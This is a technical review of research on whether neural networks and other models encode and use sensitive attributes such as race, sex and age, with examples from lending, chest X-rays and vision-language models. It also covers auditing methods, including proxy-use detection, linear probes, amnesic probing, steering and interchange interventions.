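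ITV can also be negative while a model is exploiting the attribute. Ashurst and colleagues imagine a model trained to imitate reviewers who give 5 points for a degree in maths or statistics, add a point for men and deduct one for women. If 80 per cent of mathematicians are men and 80 per cent of statisticians are women, the best model under squared error that can't see sex gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average gap between the sexes shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, yet statisticians lose points only because most of them are women. Ashurst and colleagues therefore also measure the effect along individual paths. The effect through the degree is zero for the reviewers' scores and 0.72 for the model's. ITV shows whether a model has widened a gap, but it provides little evidence of whether the model tracks the attribute.

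A gap may not appear even when a diagram meets the conditions. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the general condition and 1,000 that met the stricter one. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20 per cent of the first set with zero-one loss, and in 16 per cent of the second with a squared-error-type loss. Real data sets are not random draws, so these figures show only that the effect is not a rare exception. The conditions are more useful for ruling out an incentive than for confirming one, which requires data.

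### Models that fall short of the optimum

All these theorems describe optimal models, and no trained network is exactly optimal. Under squared error the results degrade gracefully. A model's expected error equals the lowest achievable error plus the mean squared difference between its predictions and the best ones. It follows that if a model's error is within ε of the minimum, and one of two groups makes up a share p of the population, then the gap between the groups' average predictions can differ from the optimal gap by at most

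√(ε(1/p + 1/(1 − p)))

The lowest achievable error for the blind music model is about 0.086. A model with an error within 0.0001 of that could change the gap by at most 0.02, leaving at least half of the 0.04 gap. If the smaller group were only 1 per cent of the population, the same excess error would allow a change of 0.10, and the optimal model would be a poor guide to what happens to that group.

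Accuracy on yes-or-no decisions gives much weaker guarantees. In the hiring example, the best model is right 51 per cent of the time and has a gap of 0.6, while predicting that everyone will pass is right 50 per cent of the time and has no gap. Researchers call the models that perform about equally well on a task its Rashomon set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) examines how much disparity a developer can remove by choosing among them, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a randomly chosen member may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one. A developer can therefore sometimes resist a response incentive at the optimum with little loss of accuracy, and training can also produce a dependence that the optimum doesn't require.

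Aspects of training that causal diagrams don't show also matter. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed penalised linear regression and a simplified linear network. They compared a single model trained on two groups with separate models trained on each group. Depending on the number of parameters, the strength of the penalty and the length of training, the single model could have a larger difference in error between the groups than the separate models did, even when the groups were the same size. They measured errors rather than average predictions, so their theory doesn't extend the ITV theorems to real networks. Their results still make it unsafe to infer a network's behaviour from a diagram alone.

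### When nobody knows the diagram

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal diagrams, and data alone usually can't identify the right one. Valério and colleagues use an algorithm to generate many diagrams that fit the data and a few stated assumptions, then audit the model under each. In a test on synthetic data, they calculated the share of a logistic regression's negative predictions that would turn positive if the attribute changed. With no assumptions, the average was 21 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 60. Assuming that the attribute could affect the two inputs but not the reverse raised the average to 58 per cent. Forbidding any effect on one particular input cut it to 0.4 per cent. The classifier type and training method stayed the same throughout, so these differences came from the causal assumptions.

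They then trained three classifiers to predict reoffending from the Broward County records, without race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex precede a person's criminal record and current charge. Depending on the classifier, 27 to 42 per cent of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. The intervals around these figures are narrow, but they reflect only uncertainty about the causal diagram. The method also assumes linear relationships between the variables and no hidden causes. The result shows that the predictions respond to race, but they could do so entirely through prior convictions, without the classifiers inferring race.

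*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the same problem during training. Its method groups variables into clusters, which requires far fewer statistical tests than mapping each variable separately. It then penalises the largest disparity under any of the causal adjustments that the partial diagram permits. This makes the model less vulnerable to a mistaken diagram but sacrifices some accuracy, and it doesn't establish which diagram is true.

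Another line of work infers from a model's performance which causes it must have captured. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if a system makes near-optimal decisions across a very wide range of changes to its environment, then in almost all cases those decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. When the system falls only slightly short of optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds something similar in experiments with agents that pursue sequences of goals, even when the agents perform well only on average and fail some goals completely.

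If race affects repayment, a lending model that coped with every such change would have to reflect that effect. But the bank trains its model on one set of records and doesn't require it to cope with these changes. The theorem also concerns what an observer can reconstruct from the model's decisions, so it doesn't imply that any pattern in the activations represents race.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a limit on such reconstruction. It assumes that a system's decisions are guided by an internal causal model that correctly predicts their effects in the training environment. The paper considers how much the reward predicted by that model would change if a person had belonged to another group. When reward runs from 0 to 1, observed behaviour can only narrow this difference to an interval of width 1. If the average reward for such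 people is 0.7, for example, the difference could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Because the interval is this wide and always includes zero, behaviour alone can never show that the internal model treats the groups differently, or that it treats them nearly alike.

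## Do networks learn sensitive attributes that their task does not ask for?

Probes can provide evidence that a network's behaviour alone can't, and they have found sensitive attributes in almost every image network that researchers have tested. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital through nine foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). In the six models they studied most closely, probes identified a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.94 and distinguished Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Four of those six models had learned from general photographs rather than medical images.

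A network could come to represent a sensitive attribute for at least three reasons. The attribute may help with the task. It may be a by-product of learning features, such as edges and textures, that are useful for almost any task. Or the network may have inherited it from pretraining, an earlier round of training on other data. Only an attribute that the network learned because it was useful counts as an instrumental intermediate.

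### Overlearning

The idea goes back to *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019), which uses "overlearning" to mean that a model trained for a seemingly simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that are not part of that objective. Song and Shmatikov trained networks on seven data sets, then probed the last layer before the prediction for another attribute.

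| Data | Task | Attribute recovered | Accuracy of guessing the commonest answer | Accuracy from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Mortality risk | Age, in nine bands | 16% | 33% |
| Faces | Gender | Race | 43% | 62% |
| Faces | Gender | Which of 500 people | 1% | 34% |
| Scenes | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene, out of 365 | 1% | 31% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 7% | 38% |
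| Yelp reviews | Review score | Which of 137 authors | 16% | 33% |
| Photo albums | Person's identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | 69% | 88% |

The probes beat guessing every time, though they were often wrong. The one for race misclassified 38 per cent of faces.

Song and Shmatikov stress that these attributes barely correlate with the targets. In the face data, the correlation between race and gender was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tracking race could still help a network judge gender from a face, because race and gender both affect the face, which makes it a collider, like the red car in the insurance example.

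Another of their experiments largely answers this objection. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so race could not help distinguish the training faces. They then probed these classifiers for race using White, Black, Asian and Indian faces, and recovered it with 60.8 to 62.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.2 per cent for the classifier trained on all races. The classifiers were small networks that apparently started from random weights, so inheritance from earlier training is also an unlikely explanation.

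Song and Shmatikov also tried to censor the attributes. One method, adversarial training, trains the main network against a second network that learns to infer the attribute from the main network's activations. On tweets, this cut the main network's accuracy from 76 to 58 per cent, while the probe's accuracy at naming the author fell only from 38 to 34 per cent. On faces, it cut the probe's accuracy at identifying race from 62 to 53 per cent while barely reducing the main network's accuracy, but the probe's accuracy rose back to 59 per cent when another network converted the censored activations into a form from which race was easier to infer.

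They conclude that censoring can't suppress this information, but their results are more mixed. A second method, which limits how much information the activations carry, cut the accuracy for scene type from 31 to 2.3 per cent, close to guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 percentage points. Both methods need training examples that show the attribute, so neither could have censored race in the classifiers trained on a single race.

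To find out when overlearning begins, Song and Shmatikov compared networks learning gender with networks learning race or identity at successive stages of training. The lower layers became similar very early. For identity, even the higher layers were similar. They conjecture that complex data lead a network to learn general features. As support, they report that a gender classifier trained on photos of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photos of 50 people.

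A network that has learned general features should also have a head start when retrained to predict the attribute. After retraining on a small set of labelled photos, the gender classifier identified people 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than a network trained from scratch on the same photos. For age in the medical records, there was no head start, with differences ranging from −1.2 to 0.4 points. The medical records are lists of yes-or-no facts, much closer to a bank's data than photographs are, so overlearning in images is an uncertain guide to lending models.

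### Race in medical images

Most later work concerns medical images, especially chest X-rays. The evidence suggests that networks hold much more information about race than diagnosis requires. Kim and colleagues removed the part of the activations that an attribute linearly predicted, retrained a simple classifier on the rest, and measured how much worse it detected ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Removing race lowered the AUC by 0.0015 on average, and removing sex lowered it by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure lowered it by 0.018, even though probes predicted heart failure less well than race or sex. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding among the patients explained 51 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop.

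These small drops show that the classifier could perform almost as well without a linear signal for race. The original classifier may still have used race, since retraining lets a classifier learn substitutes. A more flexible probe could still recover race from the edited activations, with an AUC of 0.91.

Much of this research responds to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), in which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can identify race from such images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later found that probes on a foundation model identified sex, age and race better than three experienced radiologists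 did on 480 chest X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues could not determine what the networks relied on. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Networks still recognised race after filtering had removed all visible anatomy, and a ninth of the image was usually enough. For heart ultrasound videos, by contrast, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex well but race less well. The race predictions seemed to come from other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups, and they did not carry over well to other hospitals.

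Gichoya and colleagues had trained networks to predict race, and had also predicted it from the activations of a model trained to detect disease. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested how much can be concluded from such a result by applying the same probe to four versions of a network. The table gives the AUC for recognising each racial group in one of their two data sets.

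| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be read as accurately from a network that had never processed an X-ray as from one trained to diagnose disease, and much of the signal was present even in an untrained network. Reading race accurately from a disease model is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to recognise it. Networks trained on race, sex and disease together recognised race much better, by about 0.17 in average AUC, but were no better at detecting disease. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the ordinary disease models used race. They found some associations between race and the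 models' outputs, including for fluid around the lungs in Black patients, and warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on one set of chest X-rays, varying the diagnostic task, the training method and other settings. The more accurately a probe could read an attribute from a network, the more the network's rate of missed illness tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to identify healthy patients, 0.71 for race when it was to detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when it was to detect a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts, meaning correlations with no clinical basis.

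The correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't establish this, because a training setting could make attributes easier to read and separately make errors more unequal. Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to diagnose disease and compared error rates at a cut-off, whereas Kim and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on top of unchanged foundation models. Training the whole network gives it more opportunity to build race into its features, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold after such training.

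Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest there. Fairness at the original hospital was a much less reliable predictor of fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data.

Research on pathology is less advanced. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) studied written pathology reports and found that information about race was spread thinly across the activations. Only a few dimensions mattered for both race and cancer site, and deleting them hardly affected accuracy or fairness. For tissue slides, a review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026), states that about 29 per cent of pathology systems perform unequally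 by sex, race or age. Errors can differ between groups for many reasons, so that figure doesn't measure how much the systems encode these attributes. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (November 2026) examines encoding in slides from ordinary clinical practice.

### Gender in vision-language models

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tried to trace where gender associations come from. They tested four vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, on more than 800 generated pictures of people at work. The figures were faceless or obscured, so nobody could tell their gender. When told to guess, the models usually answered "male". Each model gave that answer for at least 88 per cent of the hairdressers, although 92 per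 cent of US hairdressers are women.

They compared the activation pattern for each image patch with the model's representations of words such as "father" and "girl". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the patterns in the middle layers were closer to female words, but this leaning faded or reversed towards the output. Adding a pink hat to an image of a construction worker cut the male leaning by about half. The models thus associate both occupation and clothing with gender.

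Removing a gender direction from the middle layers made the models answer "female" less often, which suggests that the direction affects their answers. But the test question was about gender, so the result doesn't show that the models would use the direction for an unrelated task such as rating a job applicant.

Two comparisons address where the signal comes from. The first is between the final version of Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models, and its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The base version had similar leanings for each occupation, and its female leaning also faded in the late layers, but less sharply. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that pretraining established the pattern and later training amplified it. That is a reasonable reading, although it rests on a single model.

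In the second comparison, they gave the model only the names of occupations. The female leaning for nurses, librarians and florists grew stronger in the late layers instead of fading. They infer that the associations in the image experiments originate in the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into activations. This inference is less certain, because visual activations pass through the same later layers as text, and those layers might process the two kinds of input differently. Swapping the vision encoder while keeping the rest of the model fixed would be a more direct test.

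### Weighing the three explanations

If a network encodes an attribute because it helps with the task, making the attribute more useful should make it easier to read from the network. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues tested this with age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). In their chest X-ray data, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average three years older than those without it. They dropped some of the older patients without fluid and some of the younger patients with it, which widened the difference to 11.2 years and made age a better clue to the diagnosis.

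They trained networks on both versions of the data to detect the fluid, then probed them for age. The probe's average error was 11.8 years for the original data and 9.18 years for the altered data. Always guessing the average age in the original data gives an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained to predict age has an error of 6.4 years. The networks trained on the altered data were also slightly better at detecting fluid, with an AUC of 0.901 compared with 0.882. This comes close to the experiment that Tschantz proposed for establishing a proxy's origin, and it is good evidence that networks represent an attribute more when it is useful for their task.

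An attribute's usefulness for the task matters even more for how the network uses it. Brown and colleagues also trained some networks to predict age, and varied how strongly this second task influenced training. They could then compare networks that were trained on different data but encoded age about equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by about 1.6 per cent per decade of age when the training data had no age difference between patients with and without fluid, and by about 47 per cent per decade when the difference was 11.2 years.

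However, race could still be read from networks trained on a single race, from networks trained on everyday photographs, and even from networks with random weights. In these cases, at least some of the information about race must have been present for reasons other than its usefulness to the task. A network with random weights has learned nothing and only preserves information that was in the image. A fair test of whether training taught a network to represent race would therefore compare the trained network with an untrained copy, as Glocker and colleagues did.

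It is harder to tell whether a network inherited sensitive attributes from pretraining, because pretrained features are often general features too. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) probed three networks trained to classify everyday images, with no labels for age, race or gender. Age stood out more clearly in the activations than race or gender. The probes separated the faces they had trained on but did poorly on new ones, perhaps because they had to distinguish 126 combinations of age, race and gender with at most 128 faces for each.

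Pretraining also affects whether a network learns sensitive attributes. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that a foundation model for chest X-rays separated patients by sex and race more than a network trained directly to detect disease. A developer who builds on such a model may inherit information that training on the new task alone would not have produced. But this does not explain why the foundation model learned the attributes, which may have helped with pretraining or been a by-product of it.

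For chest X-rays, the best-supported account combines the explanations. General features make sex and race readable, the choice of pretraining affects how readable they are, and an attribute's relationship to the diagnosis affects whether the network strengthens and relies on it. The last part has direct experimental support for age, but less for race. Brown and colleagues found that making race easier or harder to read changed how unequal a heart-enlargement detector's errors were, but their experiment varied how much the network encoded race, not how useful race was in the training data.

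An experiment to separate all three explanations would have to vary the attribute's usefulness and the network's starting point independently, and include an untrained network for comparison. Each study did only part of this. Brown and colleagues varied usefulness but started every network from pretrained weights. Glocker and colleagues compared different kinds of training, including none, but did not vary how strongly race was linked to disease. Song and Shmatikov made race useless by holding it constant, which is a cleaner test than removing its correlation with the target. Their method would also work on a bank's records, with one model trained on borrowers of a single race and another on a mixed group of the same size.

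## How can one tell whether a represented attribute is being used?

A network can learn to represent race without using it to score applicants. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the most developed definition of use. It treats a model as a program, which has proxy use of a protected attribute if one of its intermediate computations is strongly associated with the attribute and causally influences the output.

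### Association and influence

One can isolate an intermediate computation by replacing it in the program with a variable. The removed piece calculates the variable from the inputs, and the rest of the program calculates the decision from the variable and the inputs. Datta and colleagues call this a decomposition. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, the removed piece could be a single question or a whole branch.

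They measure the association between the variable X and the protected attribute Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The measure accounts for how well each predicts the other because a model's inputs together can predict almost any attribute, so nearly every model would contain a proxy under a one-way measure. If only the last digit of a zip code reveals race, the digit is a perfect proxy but the whole code isn't.

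The influence of X is the probability that a person's decision changes when their inputs stay fixed but X is replaced with its value for someone else drawn at random. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some decomposition has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

One of Datta and colleagues' examples is a retailer that targets pregnant customers and hides the fact. Suppose that half of its customers are pregnant, that these customers and nobody else buy prenatal vitamins, and that half of each group read advertisements. The retailer's decision tree has two questions:

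1. Did the customer buy prenatal vitamins?
2. Does the customer read advertisements? If the answers to both questions are the same, send an advertisement for baby products. Otherwise, send nothing.

Half of the pregnant customers and half of the others get the advertisement, so an audit of outcomes would find no link with pregnancy. But the answer to the vitamin question has an association of 1 with pregnancy. Replacing a customer's answer with a random customer's changes it half the time, and every change reverses the decision, so the answer's influence is 0.5.

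Most real proxies are weaker. If vitamin purchases matched pregnancy for 90 per cent of each group, the association would fall to 0.36. In the bank example, where higher-risk borrowers made up 80 per cent of one postcode and 20 per cent of the other, the association between postcode and group is 0.16. Substantial proxies can therefore fall below a threshold that looks low on this scale.

Datta and colleagues also prove that a definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can't meet four natural requirements at once. For example, suppose U and V are two fair coin tosses, and the attribute Z is 1 if they land differently. A model that receives U and Z and reports whether U and Z differ clearly uses Z. But its output always equals V, which by itself carries no information about Z. Judged only by inputs and outputs, this model is equivalent to one that just reports V. Their definition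 of proxy use therefore applies to the program as written, so two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they use a proxy.

### Finding proxies and judging them

The detection algorithm goes through every sub-expression of the program, calculates both measures from a representative sample of people, and lists those that pass both thresholds. It finds every case that the definition covers in the chosen programming language. However, the auditor needs access to the model itself and data on the protected attribute.

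Datta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a decision tree that predicted income from US census records, with marital status as the protected attribute. They had left marital status out of the inputs, but the algorithm found that the tree was using "relationship status", which is almost the same thing. They removed that too and retrained the tree. With thresholds of 0.1 for both association and influence, the algorithm found another proxy in the new tree, a combination of age, sex and capital losses.

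A person or a compliance team, rather than the algorithm, decides whether a use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues call this judge an oracle. In a model that predicted school grades, the algorithm found that study time was a proxy for alcohol consumption. Datta and colleagues judged this appropriate, since study time is clearly relevant to grades. In a model for advertising contraceptives in Indonesia, a low level of education was a proxy for religion, which they considered potentially concerning. The two cases are more alike than these judgments imply, because education may well affect contraceptive use for reasons unrelated to religion. When the oracle rejects a use, an automatic repair that they also offer can replace part of the program with a constant.

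### Linear regression

A search through single expressions can miss a proxy made of many weak pieces. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solve this problem for models that add up weighted inputs:

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

They define a component as any sum that includes between none and all of each term, such as all of the first term and half of the third. Its association with the attribute is the square of their correlation. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. An optimisation routine looks for the most influential component above a given association, instead of checking components one by one.

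Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with that attribute. A component that combined 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another component had an influence of 14.5, which is possible because other terms in the model cancelled most of its variation.

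The method lets an auditor exempt one input whose use is justified. A component is also exempt if it stops being a proxy without that input, provided its association with the attribute is not much higher than the input's. Yeom and colleagues tested the method on an approximation of the Chicago police's scores for people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Every component with an association of at least 0.05 with race had an influence of at most 0.03. With gang membership exempt, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. This exemption assumes that the police's gang records are a fair input, which the algorithm can't check.

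They advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since a squared correlation of 0.05 means a correlation of about 0.22.

### Probing a network

A neural network is also a program, but Datta and colleagues note that a deep one written in their language would be far too large to search. Researchers instead examine the list of activations at one layer, h. Because h also contains information unrelated to race, they look for a direction within it, which is a weighted sum of activations that tracks race.

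The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, which predicts the attribute from w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the probe succeeds on people it wasn't trained on, a weighted sum of the activations contains information about the attribute. If it fails, the activations may lack that information or hold it in a form this probe can't detect.

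A powerful probe can also learn to compute an attribute that the network itself doesn't represent. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task, in which the same kind of probe learns randomly assigned labels. If it predicts these almost as well as the real attribute, its accuracy on the real attribute is little evidence that the network represents it. A second baseline is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

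These controls don't show whether the later layers use the information. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, describes a language model whose internal arrangement of demographic groups largely matched the pattern in their real survey answers. But swapping the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2 per cent of their error.

A probe can even pick out a direction that the network ignores when the network does use the attribute. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why. Suppose the activations vary along a given direction with variance σ², and their covariance with the attribute is c. A probe trained on n examples gives that direction the weight

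c / (σ² + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. The faint direction dominates, although its covariance may be an accident of sampling. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, an open language model. Editing activations along the unpenalised probe's direction left the model's predictions as far from the intended decade as they were without editing, with a squared error of 13.7. Editing along a penalised probe's direction cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained to change the output. However, they chose the penalty that worked best in the intervention, so one chosen only for how accurately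 the probe reads birth years may work less well.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe's direction into smaller features using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many candidate concepts. They deleted sets of 23 features. Deleting features that mattered for both the probe and the model reversed 10.5 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 5.9 per cent for features that mattered mainly for the probe and 1 per cent for random features. The model's answers remained valid throughout, so a general breakdown didn't cause the reversals.

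### Removing the information

If the network uses an attribute, removing it from the activations should change the output. The simplest edit subtracts the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. A new probe can often find the attribute along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the step until linear probes did no better than guessing the most common answer. They removed grammatical information from BERT, an early language model, and measured how well it still identified words. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the missing label back and retrained the output layer.

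| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal | After giving the label back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
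| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

The results for parts of speech are good evidence that the model uses them. Removing this information reduced accuracy far more than random deletion did, and restoring the label recovered nearly all of the loss. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence there is weaker. Random deletion reduced accuracy almost as much, and restoring the label brought it back only to 73.8 per cent, which suggests that the edit had also removed other information.

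Removing phrase boundaries did not hurt performance in this test, even though probes could detect them accurately. When the model guessed hidden words, the task it was trained on, the same removal lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random deletion. A null result therefore applies only to the task and inputs tested.

A null result can also be misleading if the attribute survives the edit in a form that linear probes can't detect, as race did in Kim and colleagues' edited chest X-ray activations. Later layers may also reconstruct the attribute from postcode or school, or use another copy elsewhere in the network. An auditor can check for these problems by training more flexible probes on the edited activations and by probing the later layers again after the edit. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*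 (2025) recommends two newer removal methods that target the attribute more precisely, which should reduce damage to other information.

### Steering along a direction

Steering pushes activations along a direction instead of deleting it:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v can come from a probe or from the difference between two groups' average activations, and α sets how far the activations are pushed along it. If the output changes as expected, the later layers respond to that direction. If it doesn't, the network may not use the attribute, or the test may have used the wrong direction, layer or strength.

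In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) steered a network trained to recognise individual gorillas. It had not been trained to identify sex, but a probe could predict sex from the network's activations with an AUC of 0.91. They pushed each photo's activations towards the opposite sex and checked which other gorilla the network then considered most similar. At a moderate strength, 24 per cent of the matches switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Pushing along random directions switched fewer than 4 per cent.

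A large push can produce activations that no real photo would, and the network's response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Nolting and colleagues therefore measured how far real photos' final representations lie from their nearest neighbours, and counted a steered photo as degraded if its distance was greater than that of 99 per cent of real photos. At the moderate strength, fewer than 1 per cent of the steered photos were degraded. Stronger pushes appeared to have larger effects, but degraded almost every photo. For age, steering had a substantial effect only once degradation was widespread, so the evidence that the network uses age is much weaker.

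Pushes along random directions did not have the same effect, so the effect depends on the direction. A stricter test would compare the sex direction with a direction for something else the network represents, such as the animal's pose. The experiment doesn't show that learning to recognise gorillas created the sex direction, since probes predicted sex about as well from the network before that training.

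### Swapping the attribute between two people

An interchange intervention replaces part of one person's activations with the corresponding part of another's. To test the bank's network for race, one would run it on a "base" applicant and a "source" applicant of another race, then run the base applicant again with one change:

h′ = h_base + [v·(h_source − h_base)] v

Here v has length 1. The edit replaces the base applicant's value along v with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If an attribute occupies several directions, the same swap works on all of them together, as a subspace. This method closely resembles Datta and colleagues' influence measure, which also replaces an intermediate value with another person's.

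If the score moves as the source's race would predict, the later layers respond to natural-sized differences along v, which is stronger evidence than a response to a push of arbitrary size. If the score doesn't move, v has no effect at that layer for those pairs, though the network might still use race elsewhere. A swap should also be paired with a probe because, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out, a swap shows that a location influences the output but doesn't identify the information it carries.

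Even with natural-sized swaps, the edited activations as a whole may be unnatural. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can create an illusion. In one of its toy networks, units 1 and 3 copy the input while unit 2 is always zero. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. The table shows what happens when the source's input is 1, the base's is 0, and the swap is along the diagonal between units 1 and 2.

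| | Base | Source | Base after the swap | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The swap changes the output from 0 to 1, just as changing the input would. But the output doesn't depend on unit 1, and unit 2 never varies in normal operation. Unit 3, which the swap didn't change, normally determines the output. Swapping each unit separately exposes the illusion, because neither unit 1 nor unit 2 has any effect alone. In a real network, the equivalent check is to split the direction into a part that doesn't affect later layers and a part that does, then test whether the second part normally differs between people.

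Illusions like this are a particular risk when a method learns which direction to swap by maximising the effect on the output. The best-known such method is distributed alignment search. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared it with swapping the entire activation at the same location, which involves no learning. On a published benchmark, swapping only the learned direction typically had two to three times the effect of swapping the entire activation. They attribute most of the excess to the training objective, because it largely disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the full swap.

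They recommend reporting the two effects side by side. If the whole swap does nothing, a large effect from a learned part isn't evidence that the network uses that location. This check catches exaggerated effects but would miss the toy illusion, where the part and the whole have equal effects. In a reply to the original work on the illusion, Wu and colleagues argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

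*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions produce unnatural activations. These are harmless when later layers ignore the difference, but they sometimes trigger pathways that are normally dormant. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, but no general way to tell which cases are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Testing the method first on a small network with a known mechanism helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on the bank's network.

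### Attributes that are spread out or entangled

A network can represent an attribute across several layers or, in a language model, across several words. Editing one place may have little effect even if the network relies heavily on the attribute. Tanyel and Ayvaz turned a positive film review negative by changing two words. Swapping the activations between versions at either word alone moved the model's answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer. An auditor should therefore edit several locations together before concluding that the network doesn't use an attribute. Yeom and colleagues' search could also help at a network's last layer, where the score is often a weighted sum of activations or a simple function of such a sum.

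An edit can also change too much. In photos of female gorillas nursing, the evidence for "female" often came partly from the infant, so pushing along the sex direction may also push towards "has an infant". Repeating the experiment with a direction learned only from photos without infants would show how much of the effect remains.

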